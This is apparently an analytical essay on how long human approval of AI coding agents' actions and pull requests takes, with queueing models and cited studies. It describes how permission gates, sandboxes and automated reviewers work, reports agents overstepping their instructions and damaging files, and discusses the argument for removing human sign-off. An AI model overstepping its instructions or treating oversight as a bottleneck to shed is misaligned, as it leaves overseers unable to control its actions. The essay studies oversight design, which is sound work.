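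Extra comments and revisions are a better sign of care than time spent on a page, but they don't show how many faults reviewers found. The risk score is also a model's estimate. The first trial changed two things, so the extra scrutiny might have come from the named reviewer, the warning or both. The trials that shortened the wait do not report what reviewers missed.

### Small gains on short queues

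Meta's changes shortened the wait but left most of it in place. The Monday pull request from the first section had a Time In Review of 23 hours, and an 11.6% cut would still leave more than 20 hours. The queueing example suggests that reviewers who check twice as often could save far more time, but none of these trials tested that.

All the trials that measured waiting also ended by spring 2023, before AI agents wrote much of the code. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), who built Meta's automated reviewer RADAR, describe "review bottlenecks created by AI-driven code growth".

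Reminders may work less well under those conditions. As Maddila and colleagues acknowledge, a reminder doesn't reduce the effort a pull request needs, and the reviewer puts off something else to deal with it. A reviewer with only one request usually puts off their own coding, so the request is handled sooner with little effect on other authors. If ten half-hour requests are waiting, a reminder that moves the last one to the front shortens its wait by four and a half hours but delays each of the other nine by half an hour, so the average wait doesn't change.

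A reminder can help clear a crowded queue faster if it persuades people to spend more hours reviewing. Otherwise, they can only clear it faster by spending less time on each request. Trials on short queues don't show whether reviewers would keep viewing each request for as long when the queue is crowded.

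## How long do AI agents wait when they ask permission in the middle of a task?

Nobody seems to have published a reliable measurement of how long people take to answer an AI agent's permission requests. In one experiment, each decision took about eight seconds, so a delay of many minutes probably means the person was away or busy with something else. Queues matter less than in code review because the person who answers is usually the one who started the task, though someone running several agents at once can still build up a queue.

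### What happens at a gate

A coding agent combines a language model with a program, often called a harness, that carries out the actions the model proposes. A gate in the middle of a run usually works like this:

1. The model proposes an action, such as running a command or deleting a file.
2. The harness checks the action against its rules. Many harnesses have a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks a command can reach, and let actions inside it go ahead without asking.
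3. If the rules require approval, the harness holds the action and shows the person a request. Approval latency starts here.
4. The person notices the request, reads it, and approves or refuses.
5. After an approval, the harness runs the action and the model continues. After a refusal, the model can look for another way. If nobody answers, the harness keeps waiting or gives up.

Only the reading and deciding in step 4 is active review time. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company's coding agent, Codex, also lets the person approve that type of action for the rest of the session. One approval can therefore remove several later permission requests.

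Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, calls a stretch of an agent's work "watched" if a person is there to answer and "unwatched" otherwise. Four of the five harnesses Joshi tested on this point wait for an answer without a time limit. If the work is unwatched, a request made at 18:00 can hold up the task until the person returns at 9:00. A time limit would shorten the recorded wait, but the task might then end unfinished.

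### Five gates in one task

Suppose a task has five gates. At 90% of them the person is at the screen and answers within a minute. At the other 10% the person is away, and the request waits two hours. If we count each quick answer as a full minute, the expected delay per gate is

0.9 × 1 min + 0.1 × 120 min = 12.9 min

or about 65 minutes for the task. Five decisions of 10 seconds take 50 seconds, so the active share is about 1.3%.

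| Change to the example | Mean delay per gate | Mean delay per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9 min | 65 min |
| Decisions take no time at all | 12.7 min | 64 min |
| Person is away at 5% of gates | 7.0 min | 35 min |
| Person is away for one hour, not two | 6.9 min | 35 min |

Few tasks would lose 65 minutes. If absences at different gates are independent, 59% of tasks (0.9⁵) have none and lose five minutes at most. A third have one and lose just over two hours, and the remaining 8% lose four hours or more.

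Treating the requests as independent probably exaggerates the repeat waits, since someone who has just answered one request is likely to be there for the next. But the example leaves out nights. If one gate in a hundred took 15 hours because the person was away, the expected delay per gate would rise from 13 minutes to 22.

### What anyone has measured

The closest published figures come from *TraceLab* (2026), an analysis of coding-agent sessions. The median gap before the user's next message was 1.4 minutes, and the 90th percentile was 20.6 minutes. These gaps made up 92.3% of all session time, while text generation took 3.3% and tool runs took 4.8%.

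Most of the idle time came from sessions that people left open for hours or days. In many of those the agent had probably finished, so the idle time doesn't show that agents spend nine tenths of their time blocked. The gaps may also leave out permission waits altogether, because approving a command is different from sending a message.

When an agent stops for a person, it is often for something other than approval. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, analyzes a sample of 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. When Claude stopped itself, it was to get approval or confirmation 11% of the time and to offer a choice between approaches 35% of the time.

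Organisations that use these agents could measure the wait themselves. According to Anthropic's documentation, the detailed logs that Claude Code can export record the permission wait separately from the time the command takes to run. These logs would show how long each request waited for an answer, but not when the person started reading it. They would probably understate how long people in general take to answer, because those who take longest have the most reason to turn the requests off.

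Active decision time is easier to measure. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) ran an online experiment with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. One group of 34 had to allow or deny all 18 of the agent's actions. They took an average of 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds per decision. Participants were working through the task on their screens, so this figure does not measure how long a request waits for someone who has left.

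### How often agents stop to ask

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex use at OpenAI. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed approval, or about one in 14. At that rate, a task that needed approval five times would contain about 70 actions. The ratio depends on the work and on how the user sets up the sandbox.

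Anthropic doesn't give a comparable rate for Claude Code, but its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that permission prompts ask developers to make "dozens or hundreds" of important security decisions a day. At eight seconds each, 200 decisions would take about 27 minutes, which is still a small part of a working day but no longer negligible.

Quick answers also require somebody to stay near the screen, which neither waiting time nor active review time measures. Anthropic says in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that under the default permissions of the time, a user could not start a large task and walk away. If a developer sits beside an agent for an hour and answers five requests within seconds, the recorded wait is almost zero, although the developer may have got little else done.

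### Switching the requests off

Many users avoid the wait by letting the agent proceed without them. Anthropic's figures use different denominators, so they can't be added or compared directly:

| What users did in Claude Code | Share |
|---|---|
| Ran with full automatic approval, users with fewer than 50 sessions | About 20% of sessions |
| Ran with full automatic approval, users with about 750 sessions | Over 40% of sessions |
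| Started in the mode that skips permission checks | 25% of interactive sessions |
| Had ever skipped checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% of users |
| Had written a rule allowing some shell commands, June 2026 | 49.5% of active command-line users |

Experienced users still supervised Claude, interrupting it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in, though it adds that experienced users may just have attempted harder tasks.

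Both companies have also built software that answers in the user's place. In Codex, a second agent reviews each request to leave the sandbox. According to OpenAI's documentation, this changes who reviews the request but does not itself give the agent wider permissions. In the snapshot, the reviewing agent approved 713 of the 720 requests. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Users were thus asked three times instead of 720, a 240-fold reduction, which is slightly more than the 200-fold reduction that Trębacz and colleagues report.

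Claude Code's equivalent, auto mode, became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. If the agent is running without a screen on which to ask, the program ends the run instead, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

### What a 97% approval rate can't show

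In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. The company says most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but it also sees the high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

An approval rate alone doesn't show how carefully a reviewer checks requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, five of them dangerous, and two reviewers each approve 97%. The careful reviewer might refuse the five dangerous requests and 25 others that are merely unhelpful, while the careless one might refuse 30 at random and would most likely miss all five dangerous ones.

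OpenAI's automated reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests in an internal sample, which OpenAI counts as evidence that the tool is usable. In separate synthetic tests, it refused 90.3% of actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. If a reviewer with such a high approval rate can be useful, a person who approves 97% of requests can be too.

Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they push back when there is more to consider. But users may reject a plan because they want a better one, whereas they usually refuse a command because they don't want it to run, so the two rates measure different kinds of judgement.

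Better evidence comes from showing people a request they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The gap is too large to dismiss easily, but 13.6% may be too low for ordinary use. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so their own files weren't at risk. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Those sessions weren't randomly assigned, so the kind of work or user may explain some of the difference.

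### What very short decisions say about attention

A quick decision can still be careful. Yan's participants approved 94% of the actions that the task required and 40% of those that went beyond it. They could tell the two apart in about eight seconds because each prompt described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money.

The 34 participants still approved many actions they hadn't requested. The most commonly approved was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of them allowed and which did little harm. Without that call, the approval rate for unrequested actions drops to 32%. But twelve people let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, and twelve let it read private messages.

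Spending more time on each decision did not clearly help people block unrequested actions. Another group in the experiment saw only ten prompts because a model had let the other eight actions through. They spent about 12 seconds on each prompt and blocked 54% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided on all 18 actions. The ten prompts included all seven unrequested actions, so they were probably harder on average.

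Coding agents give people less information to base a decision on. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of permission designs, found that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of file damage by agents, gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Nobody can open and read more than a very short script in eight seconds. Someone who approves that quickly already knew the script, trusted the agent or didn't look, and the timing alone doesn't show which.

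The same study linked 31 of the reports to uninformative prompts and 80 to users who had turned on automatic approval. These counts include only things that went wrong, so they don't show which practice is riskier.

Developers describe their own attention as uneven. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests:

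- 47.7% said they read requests carefully;
- 33.6% said they skim them;
- 20.6% said they approve by default;
- 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

About 77% also said they take more care with requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the true figures may be lower. Still, someone who spends three seconds on each of 95 routine requests and a minute and a half on each of the other five averages about seven seconds per request, much the same as someone who gives every request a quick look.

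A change over time is a better sign of inattention than the average. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Salerno and colleagues found the same fatigue in interviews, where one developer complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

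## How long does finished agent work wait for human review?

The most detailed data come from one software company, where pull requests written with AI took about a fifth longer to get through human review than comparable ones written without it. But on public GitHub, pull requests from coding agents merge several times faster than people's. Much of that speed probably comes from pull requests that only the person running the agent looked at.

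Unlike permission prompts, finished work usually goes to a colleague, who may have many other requests to deal with. Active review is a small share of the total delay, but when reviewers have little spare time, the length of each review affects the wait far more than that share suggests.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. He and his colleagues followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline.

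Conditions at the company were favourable, with no limit on spending on AI tools and many new code repositories. The study's main estimate of the effect of AI use is a 1.46-fold increase. This excludes any rise that all developers shared, because the study compares developers with colleagues in the same month. Reviewers had to deal with the extra pull requests whatever their cause.

The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing grew to 1.5 times. He et al. say that the load per reviewer roughly doubled, but they appear to have divided all pull requests by the number of reviewers, which would include pull requests that no person reviewed. The share with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, which suggests that the number each reviewer handled rose to about 1.6 times its early-2025 level.

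### How much longer AI-written pull requests took

Besides pickup and review lead, the study measures an earlier phase, coding lead, which runs from the first commit (the first saved set of edits) to the opening of the pull request. The company labels pull requests that it attributes to AI, and by April 2026 about 90% had the label. For each phase, the researchers fitted this regression:

log(1 + t) = author + month + β × AI + ζ₁ log(1 + lines) + ζ₂ log(1 + files) + error

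Here t is the length of the phase, and AI is 1 for a labelled pull request and 0 for any other. The author term controls for whatever is constant about one developer, the month term for whatever affected everybody that month, and the last two terms for the size of the change. So β compares AI-labelled pull requests with others of the same size by the same author in the same month. A coefficient of 0.181 means the phase is e^0.181 = 1.198 times as long, or 19.8% longer.

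| Phase | Coefficient after June 2025 | AI-labelled pull requests took |
|---|---|---|
| Coding lead | −0.028 | 2.8% less time |
| Pickup | +0.139 | 14.9% more |
| Review lead | +0.181 | 19.8% more |
| Whole cycle | +0.202 | 22.4% more |

These differences are modest. For the Monday pull request from the first section, the percentages would add 48 minutes to pickup and about 3 hours 40 minutes to review lead. The pull request's author would probably notice the added review lead, but a weekend delays a request sent on a Friday afternoon far more.

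The percentages are also rough for short phases, because the regression adds 1 to every duration before taking the logarithm. If the study measured time in hours, a one-hour pickup would grow by 18 minutes, not 9.

He and colleagues conclude that the extra delay is concentrated in review lead and that the pickup delay is small by comparison. The coefficients support a weaker claim. Each is a proportion of its own phase, and the 14.9% for pickup is not far below the 19.8% for review lead. Both clearly differ from zero, but that doesn't show that they differ from each other.

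Review lead probably accounts for most of the extra delay. It adds more hours than pickup if it is at least three quarters as long as pickup, which it probably is. To account for 80% of the extra delay, it would have to be three times as long as pickup. The published percentages don't show how large its share is.

Total cycle time also grew by a larger percentage than any of its phases. This could not happen if the percentages covered the same pull requests and the effect was the same for each. They probably cover different pull requests, because one that no person reviewed has a total cycle time but no pickup time. Averaging logarithms instead of hours can also produce this discrepancy.

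The comparison is correlational, and the label might go to work that is harder in ways that size doesn't capture. By the end of the study, only about one pull request in ten lacked the label, and those may be unusual. But late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, which the researchers think makes their estimate of the delay too low.

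### What fills the extra review lead

Review lead includes the waits between rounds, and longer waits are a more likely explanation for the extra time at this company than slower reading. AI-labelled pull requests went through about as many rounds as others, so the number of rounds doesn't explain the difference. They also drew about 9% more human comments, which He et al. take as a sign that reviewers engaged more with them. That may be partly right, but, as with Meta's larger diffs, slower reading would add only minutes to a typical review.

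The timestamps don't show who caused the pauses. Someone running several agents at once may be slow to return to each pull request, and most of the long-open pull requests in the Microsoft sample were waiting for their authors.

Reviewers may also put off AI-written changes. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries. Respondents said they were more likely to defer an AI-written pull request, pass it to someone else or reject it when the author gave no rationale, showed no testing beyond the automatic checks, or didn't seem to take responsibility for the code. They did not reject pull requests simply because AI wrote them. These are self-reports, partly in response to hypothetical scenarios, so they don't show how often reviewers defer.

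The number of review rounds may not be flat elsewhere, so the delay could be larger than at this company. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

### A slower queue for everyone

The regression cannot measure how much the extra volume slowed reviews overall. If the extra pull requests delay every request in October by a day, the month term absorbs the whole delay, and β measures only the difference between AI-labelled requests and the rest.

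Across the company, the 90th percentile of the time from first commit to merge rose through 2025 to about 66 hours, then fell in early 2026. The researchers attribute the fall to a change in the set of pull requests that got a full review. For pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer, the 90th percentile peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. The share of merged pull requests that got such a review dropped from a peak of about 48% to 21%.

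The queue for full review may never have returned to its earlier speed, as He and colleagues say, but the 73-hour and 63-hour figures probably describe different kinds of work. If the company stopped giving easy changes a full review, the remaining ones would be harder and slower to review even if nobody had become busier. The monthly figures for the slowest tenth are also noisy, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

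The median reviewer kept writing about three reviews with comments a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Over the same period, AI review spread from about 19% to about 84% of pull requests. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow AI-written work with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain.

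### Why agents' pull requests merge faster on public GitHub

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected the full pull-request history of 2,860 public GitHub projects that had at least one pull request from an agent and one from a person. Agents' pull requests had a shorter median time to merge than people's in every month studied.

| Merged pull requests | May 2025 | Early 2026 |
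|---|---|---|
| Agents: median time to merge | About 20 min | 2–3 h |
| People: median time to merge | About 5 h | About 8 h |
| Agents: no human review | Over 50% | About 12% |
| People: no human review | About 14% | About 14% |

The 20-minute median is weak evidence of how quickly reviewers worked. At the start, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. If those merged fastest, the median pull request was one that nobody reviewed. By early 2026 only about 12% were unreviewed, so the median one had been reviewed. That change would have raised the median a great deal even if every reviewer had worked as fast as before.

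The rise for human authors, from about five hours to eight, is more informative because the unreviewed share hardly changed. It could mean that reviewers were busier, perhaps with agents' work. But every project in the sample had some agent activity, which leaves no comparison group, and the study makes no causal claim.

A recorded review may also come from the person who ran the agent. On average, only the author took part in the discussion of 40.1% of a project's agent pull requests, compared with 21.5% of people's. A second person took part in about 25% of agents' pull requests and 48% of people's. Whether a discussion involving only the author counts as independent review depends on whether the agent or its user is considered the author. Agarwal and colleagues show that this choice determines whether independent review is more or less common for agents' work than for people's. It also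 matters a lot for approval latency, because someone checking work they have just requested doesn't have to wait for a colleague.

### One agent accounts for most of the instant merges

Several other studies use AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by five coding agents, so their results overlap and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent pull requests in projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity:

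- 61.4% had no recorded review;
- 22.7% had reviews only from AI agents;
- 15.9% showed some human participation.

The 61.4% figure overstates how often nobody looked at a pull request. Duma and colleagues counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone had approved it. At the company with the doubling target, about half of all pull requests were approved without comment. The 61.4% also depends on which projects use agents. In the projects where the researchers could compare agents with people, people took part in 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of other people's.

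However, about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests in those projects were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with 1.6% on people's pull requests. Such an instruction from someone other than the author would end pickup time, even though nobody had evaluated the code.

*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found that 28.3% of 33,707 agent pull requests merged within a minute. How quickly pull requests merge depends heavily on which agent wrote them. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) gives the median time to merge or closure for each agent.

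| Agent | Merged within a minute | Median time to merge or closure | Share merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 42.9% | About 1 min | 82.6% |
| Cursor | Not reported | 54 min | 65.2% |
| Claude Code | 2.9% | 1 h 57 min | 59.0% |
| Devin | 1.0% | 8 h 55 min | 53.8% |
| GitHub Copilot | 0.1% | 13 h | 43.0% |

Codex produced nearly two thirds of the pull requests and, by these figures, about 98% of the instant merges. A median across all five agents therefore mostly reflects how people use Codex. The median Copilot pull request took 13 hours, longer than the typical human-written one in the projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied, although the samples differ.

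No one can read and approve a median-sized change within a minute of the pull request opening, so either no one reviewed these changes or someone had read them before the pull request existed, perhaps in the agent's own interface. In the second case, the review time falls in coding lead, and a study that measures from opening misses it. Dao and colleagues also found that the instant merges were smaller, with a median of 68 changed lines compared with 104 for the rest, so part of the speed reflects easier work.

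Selection of this kind could hide a delay like the one at the company. Suppose that 60 of an agent's 100 pull requests merge within a minute because its user accepts them, and the other 40 wait ten hours for a colleague, while people's pull requests all wait eight hours. The agent's median is under a minute, yet the 40 that need a colleague's approval each wait two hours longer than a person's. At the company, AI-labelled pull requests were about as likely as others to get a human review, in a regression that adjusted for author, month and size. Its figures are therefore better evidence of how long agents' work waits for review than the public medians are.

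Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people in popular Python projects. They found several differences in the size, review and integration of the changes, but describe most as small in practice. Their sample leaves out rejected work, which may have taken much of the reviewers' time.

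### AI reviewers stop the clock early

AI tools also review pull requests, and they respond much faster than people do. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 248,641 pull requests that AI agents had both written and reviewed. The median time from opening to the first AI review was 1.2 minutes when the two agents were different products and 4.7 minutes when they were the same product.

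The difference between the same-product and different-product medians seems to come from which tools do the reviewing. Google's Gemini Code Assist had a median of 0.5 minutes and GitHub Copilot had a median of 17.7 minutes, and Copilot did most of the same-product reviews. The same-product median is less reliable because timestamps were complete for only 32% of those cases, compared with 79% of the different-product cases.

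If pickup time counts any response, it will therefore mostly measure how quickly these tools respond. If an AI reviewer had commented on the Monday pull request at 10:03, pickup time would have been three minutes instead of 5 hours 20 minutes, and review lead would have been 23 hours 37 minutes, including the rest of the wait for a human.

The error also grows as AI review spreads. At the company with the doubling target, a median pickup time that counted AI reviews would have dropped to minutes once most pull requests got one, even if people were responding no sooner. An organisation comparing its pickup times from before and after it adopted AI review would have to count only human responses, as He and colleagues did.

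### When reviewing time drives the wait

The queueing formula from the section on why requests wait also applies to a busy reviewer. In that section, an ordinary reviewer who received one half-hour request every ten hours and checked for requests every four hours caused almost no congestion.

Now suppose that 1.8 requests arrive per hour, about twice the load of Blink's busiest reviewer. At half an hour each, reviews take up 1.8 × 0.5 = 90% of the reviewer's time. Congestion is then

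1.8 × 0.5 / (2 × (1 − 0.9)) = 4.5 hours

The 0.5 in this formula is the average squared review time, in hours squared, and it has the same numerical value as the mean review time only by coincidence. The reviewer's absences again add two hours and the review itself takes half an hour, so approval latency averages seven hours.

| | Utilisation | Congestion | Absence | Approval latency | Active share |
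|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 requests an hour | 90% | 4 h 30 min | 2 h | 7 h | 7% |
| Reviewer looks every two hours | 90% | 4 h 30 min | 1 h | 6 h | 8% |
| Half the requests go to someone else | 45% | 25 min | 2 h | 2 h 55 min | 17% |
| Reviews take half as long | 45% | 12 min | 2 h | 2 h 27 min | 10% |

Halving review time now saves more than four and a half hours, while checking for finished work twice as often saves one hour. For the ordinary reviewer, checking more often helped far more than halving review time.

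The active share understates how much reviewing time matters when the reviewer is overloaded. It is 7% for the overloaded reviewer and 20% for the ordinary one, but it counts only the time spent on one particular request. That request also waits while the reviewer reads others. In the overloaded case, the average wait is six and a half hours, and the reviewer is working on other requests for about 6.3 of them. Each minute saved per review shortens all of those reviews, and so shortens the wait.

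Congestion rises faster as a reviewer nears full capacity. Adding one request every ten hours, which is the ordinary reviewer's entire load, would raise it from 4.5 hours to 9.5. At two requests an hour, a reviewer has no spare time and the queue grows without limit.

Most reviewers at the company were probably far from this point. If every developer reviewed as many pull requests as they wrote, and 68% of pull requests got a human review, each developer would have done about 30 reviews in April 2026. At half an hour each, those reviews would take 15 hours, or about 9% of working time, and congestion would add about three minutes to the wait. But He and colleagues report that a few very high-volume reviewers pull up the average number of reviews per person. Doubling the load would barely change the wait for a reviewer who goes from spending 5% of working time on reviews to 10%, but it would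 increase the delay from congestion from 25 minutes to four and a half hours for one who goes from 45% to 90%.

A reviewer can also run out of time even if they review for only part of the day. Fewer than four half-hour reviews fill 90% of a two-hour daily slot. The formula doesn't describe a fixed daily slot exactly, but as the slot fills, requests will pile up in much the same way.

The example is too optimistic in other respects. It assumes that the reviewer clears the whole queue before leaving, which at this load would take an average of 36 hours of reviewing after every four-hour absence. A real reviewer would go home with requests still waiting. The formula also assumes that requests arrive at random, but agents can deliver in batches. If someone runs five agents overnight and all five pull requests are ready at 9:00, the last one reviewed waits two hours while the reviewer handles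 the others, even if the reviewer has nothing else to do.

Reviews can become shorter because authors submit smaller changes, explain them better or test them more thoroughly, or because reviewers read less. The formula gives the same saving whatever the reason. Silent approvals at the company doubled, which could mean that reviewers read less or that more changes needed no comment.

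## Does the split support removing human sign-off or only shortening the wait?

When waiting makes up most of approval latency, the split supports shortening the wait, because that would save most of the time that removing human sign-off would save. The case for removal gets stronger once waits are short and agents are fast, because reviewing the work then takes longer than doing it. The decision also depends on how many mistakes reviewers stop and how much harm those mistakes would have done, which the split doesn't measure.

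### Amdahl's law and the argument for removal

The argument for removal usually starts from Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967. It gives the speed-up of a whole process when only part of it gets faster:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, N is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is the overall speed-up. S cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), however large N is. The law originally described computers with many processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to people working with AI agents, where the agents are the processors and human judgment is the part that doesn't speed up.

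Suppose an agent works on a task for an hour, the result waits eight hours for a reviewer, and the review takes 30 minutes.

| Change | Agent's work | Waiting | Review | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 h | 8 h | 30 min | 9 h 30 min | – |
| Agent ten times faster | 6 min | 8 h | 30 min | 8 h 36 min | 1.1-fold |
| No waiting | 1 h | 0 | 30 min | 1 h 30 min | 6.3-fold |
| No sign-off | 1 h | 0 | 0 | 1 h | 9.5-fold |

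The agent's work takes only 10.5% of the total time, so even an infinitely fast agent would speed up the process by a factor of 1.12. As agents get faster, the human step takes up a larger share of the total time, and a firm that drops the step can work faster than one that keeps it.

The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes an early version of this argument, using high-frequency trading as its example. If a human overseer accounts for half the time each trading decision takes, the program can never run more than twice as fast as it does now, however good it becomes. The essay predicts that competition will favour systems that act alone unless they are considerably worse, but says that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow or stop this.

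Some teams that rely heavily on agents do report that people now limit their pace. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It cites Amdahl's law and calls human code review a new bottleneck, but warns that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. Boonstra (2026), in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, describes the same shift in a team at Google's Office of the CTO, where one of Boonstra's own pull requests was too large for any single reviewer to grasp. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, reports that people's capacity for quality checks became the limit for an OpenAI team that built an internal product without writing any code by hand.

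Anthropic added an automated reviewer that reads every proposed change before it can merge. Boonstra's team changed how people approve. Only Lopopolo's team stopped requiring human review, though its engineers can still choose to review a pull request. None of the three teams published how its delay divides between waiting and reading, so "review is the bottleneck" could mean either that reviewers are slow to start or that they have too much to read.

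### Most of the saving comes from the wait

In the example, removing sign-off saves 8.5 hours and ending the wait saves 8, or 94% of that. Leaving rework aside, the proportion is always one minus the active share:

waiting time ÷ (waiting time + active review time) = 1 − active share

If active review takes up 18% of approval time, the estimated upper limit for all of Google's changes combined, then ending the wait alone would save 82% as much time as removing sign-off. The true share is somewhat lower than 82%, because removing sign-off would also remove the corrections reviewers ask for and the time they take.

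The chief executive of Tailscale, a networking company, writes in apenwarr.ca's *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower* (2026) that a 30-minute bug fix takes five hours once a colleague has to review it and about a week if a team of architects must first approve a design. Almost all the extra time is waiting. If an AI writes the fix in three minutes instead of 30, that saves 27 minutes out of five hours. The tenfold figure is a rule of thumb from his own experience, and he says he knows of no theoretical basis for it.

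In practice nobody ends the wait completely. Meta's most successful trial cut Time In Review by 11.6%, which would save 59 minutes of the 8.5 hours in the example. This modest saving is slightly more than the 54 minutes saved by making the agent ten times faster.

### When reading takes longer than the work

Those who favour removing sign-off reply that agents will keep getting faster and reviewers won't. If the agent needs only six minutes and a reviewer is always free to start at once, the task takes 36 minutes with review and six without.

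| | Agent works for 1 h | Agent works for 6 min |
|---|---|---|
| Review after an 8-hour wait | 9 h 30 min | 8 h 36 min |
| Review with no wait | 1 h 30 min | 36 min |
| No sign-off | 1 h | 6 min |
| Share of the saving that comes from ending the wait | 94% | 94% |
| Further speed-up from dropping review | 1.5-fold | 6-fold |

Both sides can be right about this table, depending on whether they measure hours saved or speed-up. In either column, ending the wait saves 94% of the hours that removing sign-off would save, because those hours don't depend on the agent's speed. The further speed-up from removing the review does depend on the agent's speed, since it equals one plus the review time divided by the agent's working time.

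Which figure matters depends on how the work is arranged. For one finished feature, the difference between 36 minutes and six is rarely important. But if ten such tasks each need the previous one approved first, they take six hours instead of one. The agent can do other work in the meantime, but the chain of ten still takes six hours.

More parallel work also takes more reviewer time. An agent that finishes a task every six minutes produces 80 in an eight-hour day, if somebody can supply that many. At half an hour each, reviewing them takes 40 hours, which would fill the whole day of five reviewers. With fewer reviewers, the queue would grow every day, however promptly they started. *The Final Bottleneck*, a blog post by a software developer, proposes limiting the inflow in such cases, and gives the example of a project that automatically closes pull requests from anyone its maintainers don't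 already trust.

Lopopolo's team may have produced more code than its engineers had time to review. Each engineer's agents produced an average of 3.5 pull requests a day. At half an hour each, reviewing them would have taken an hour and three quarters, which is a lot but possible. However, the codebase reached about a million lines after some 1,500 pull requests, an average of nearly 700 lines each, compared with a median of 24 at Google. If each pull request had taken two hours to read, reviewing would have filled seven hours of every engineer's day.

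Skipping review also created extra work. The team spent every Friday, a fifth of its week, cleaning up poor AI output until it built agents to do most of the cleanup.

### What a short wait costs

A reviewer can only start promptly if they usually have nothing else in hand. Suppose one reviewer is always on call and reviews average 30 minutes, with most short and a few long, as in the earlier queueing examples. Without absences, only congestion is left, and the mean wait is

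30 minutes × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where ρ is utilisation. The table applies this to the task with one hour of agent work.

| Utilisation | Mean wait | Reviewer's paid time per request | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 h 30 min | 33 min | 6 h |
| 80% | 2 h | 38 min | 3 h 30 min |
| 50% | 30 min | 1 h | 2 h |
| 17% | 6 min | 3 h | 1 h 36 min |

Reducing the share of time reviewers are busy from 90% to 50% adds 27 minutes of paid time per request and saves four hours of waiting. Reducing it from 50% to 17% adds another two hours of paid time and saves only 24 minutes. So some idle time is probably worth paying for if an organisation cares about speed, but getting the wait close to zero usually isn't.

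Reviewers can fill the idle time with work that they don't mind interrupting. But if they put off requests to finish that work, the formula has to account for absence again. Agents also run at night. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40, so covering every hour takes more than four people even when requests are rare.

Sharing reviewers reduces the idle time needed to keep waits short. If five people on call take requests from one queue and each is 90% busy, the mean wait falls from 4.5 hours to about 46 minutes, because a request waits only when all five are occupied. If each is 50% busy, the mean wait is under two minutes. This assumes that any of the five can review any request and that whoever is free takes the next one.

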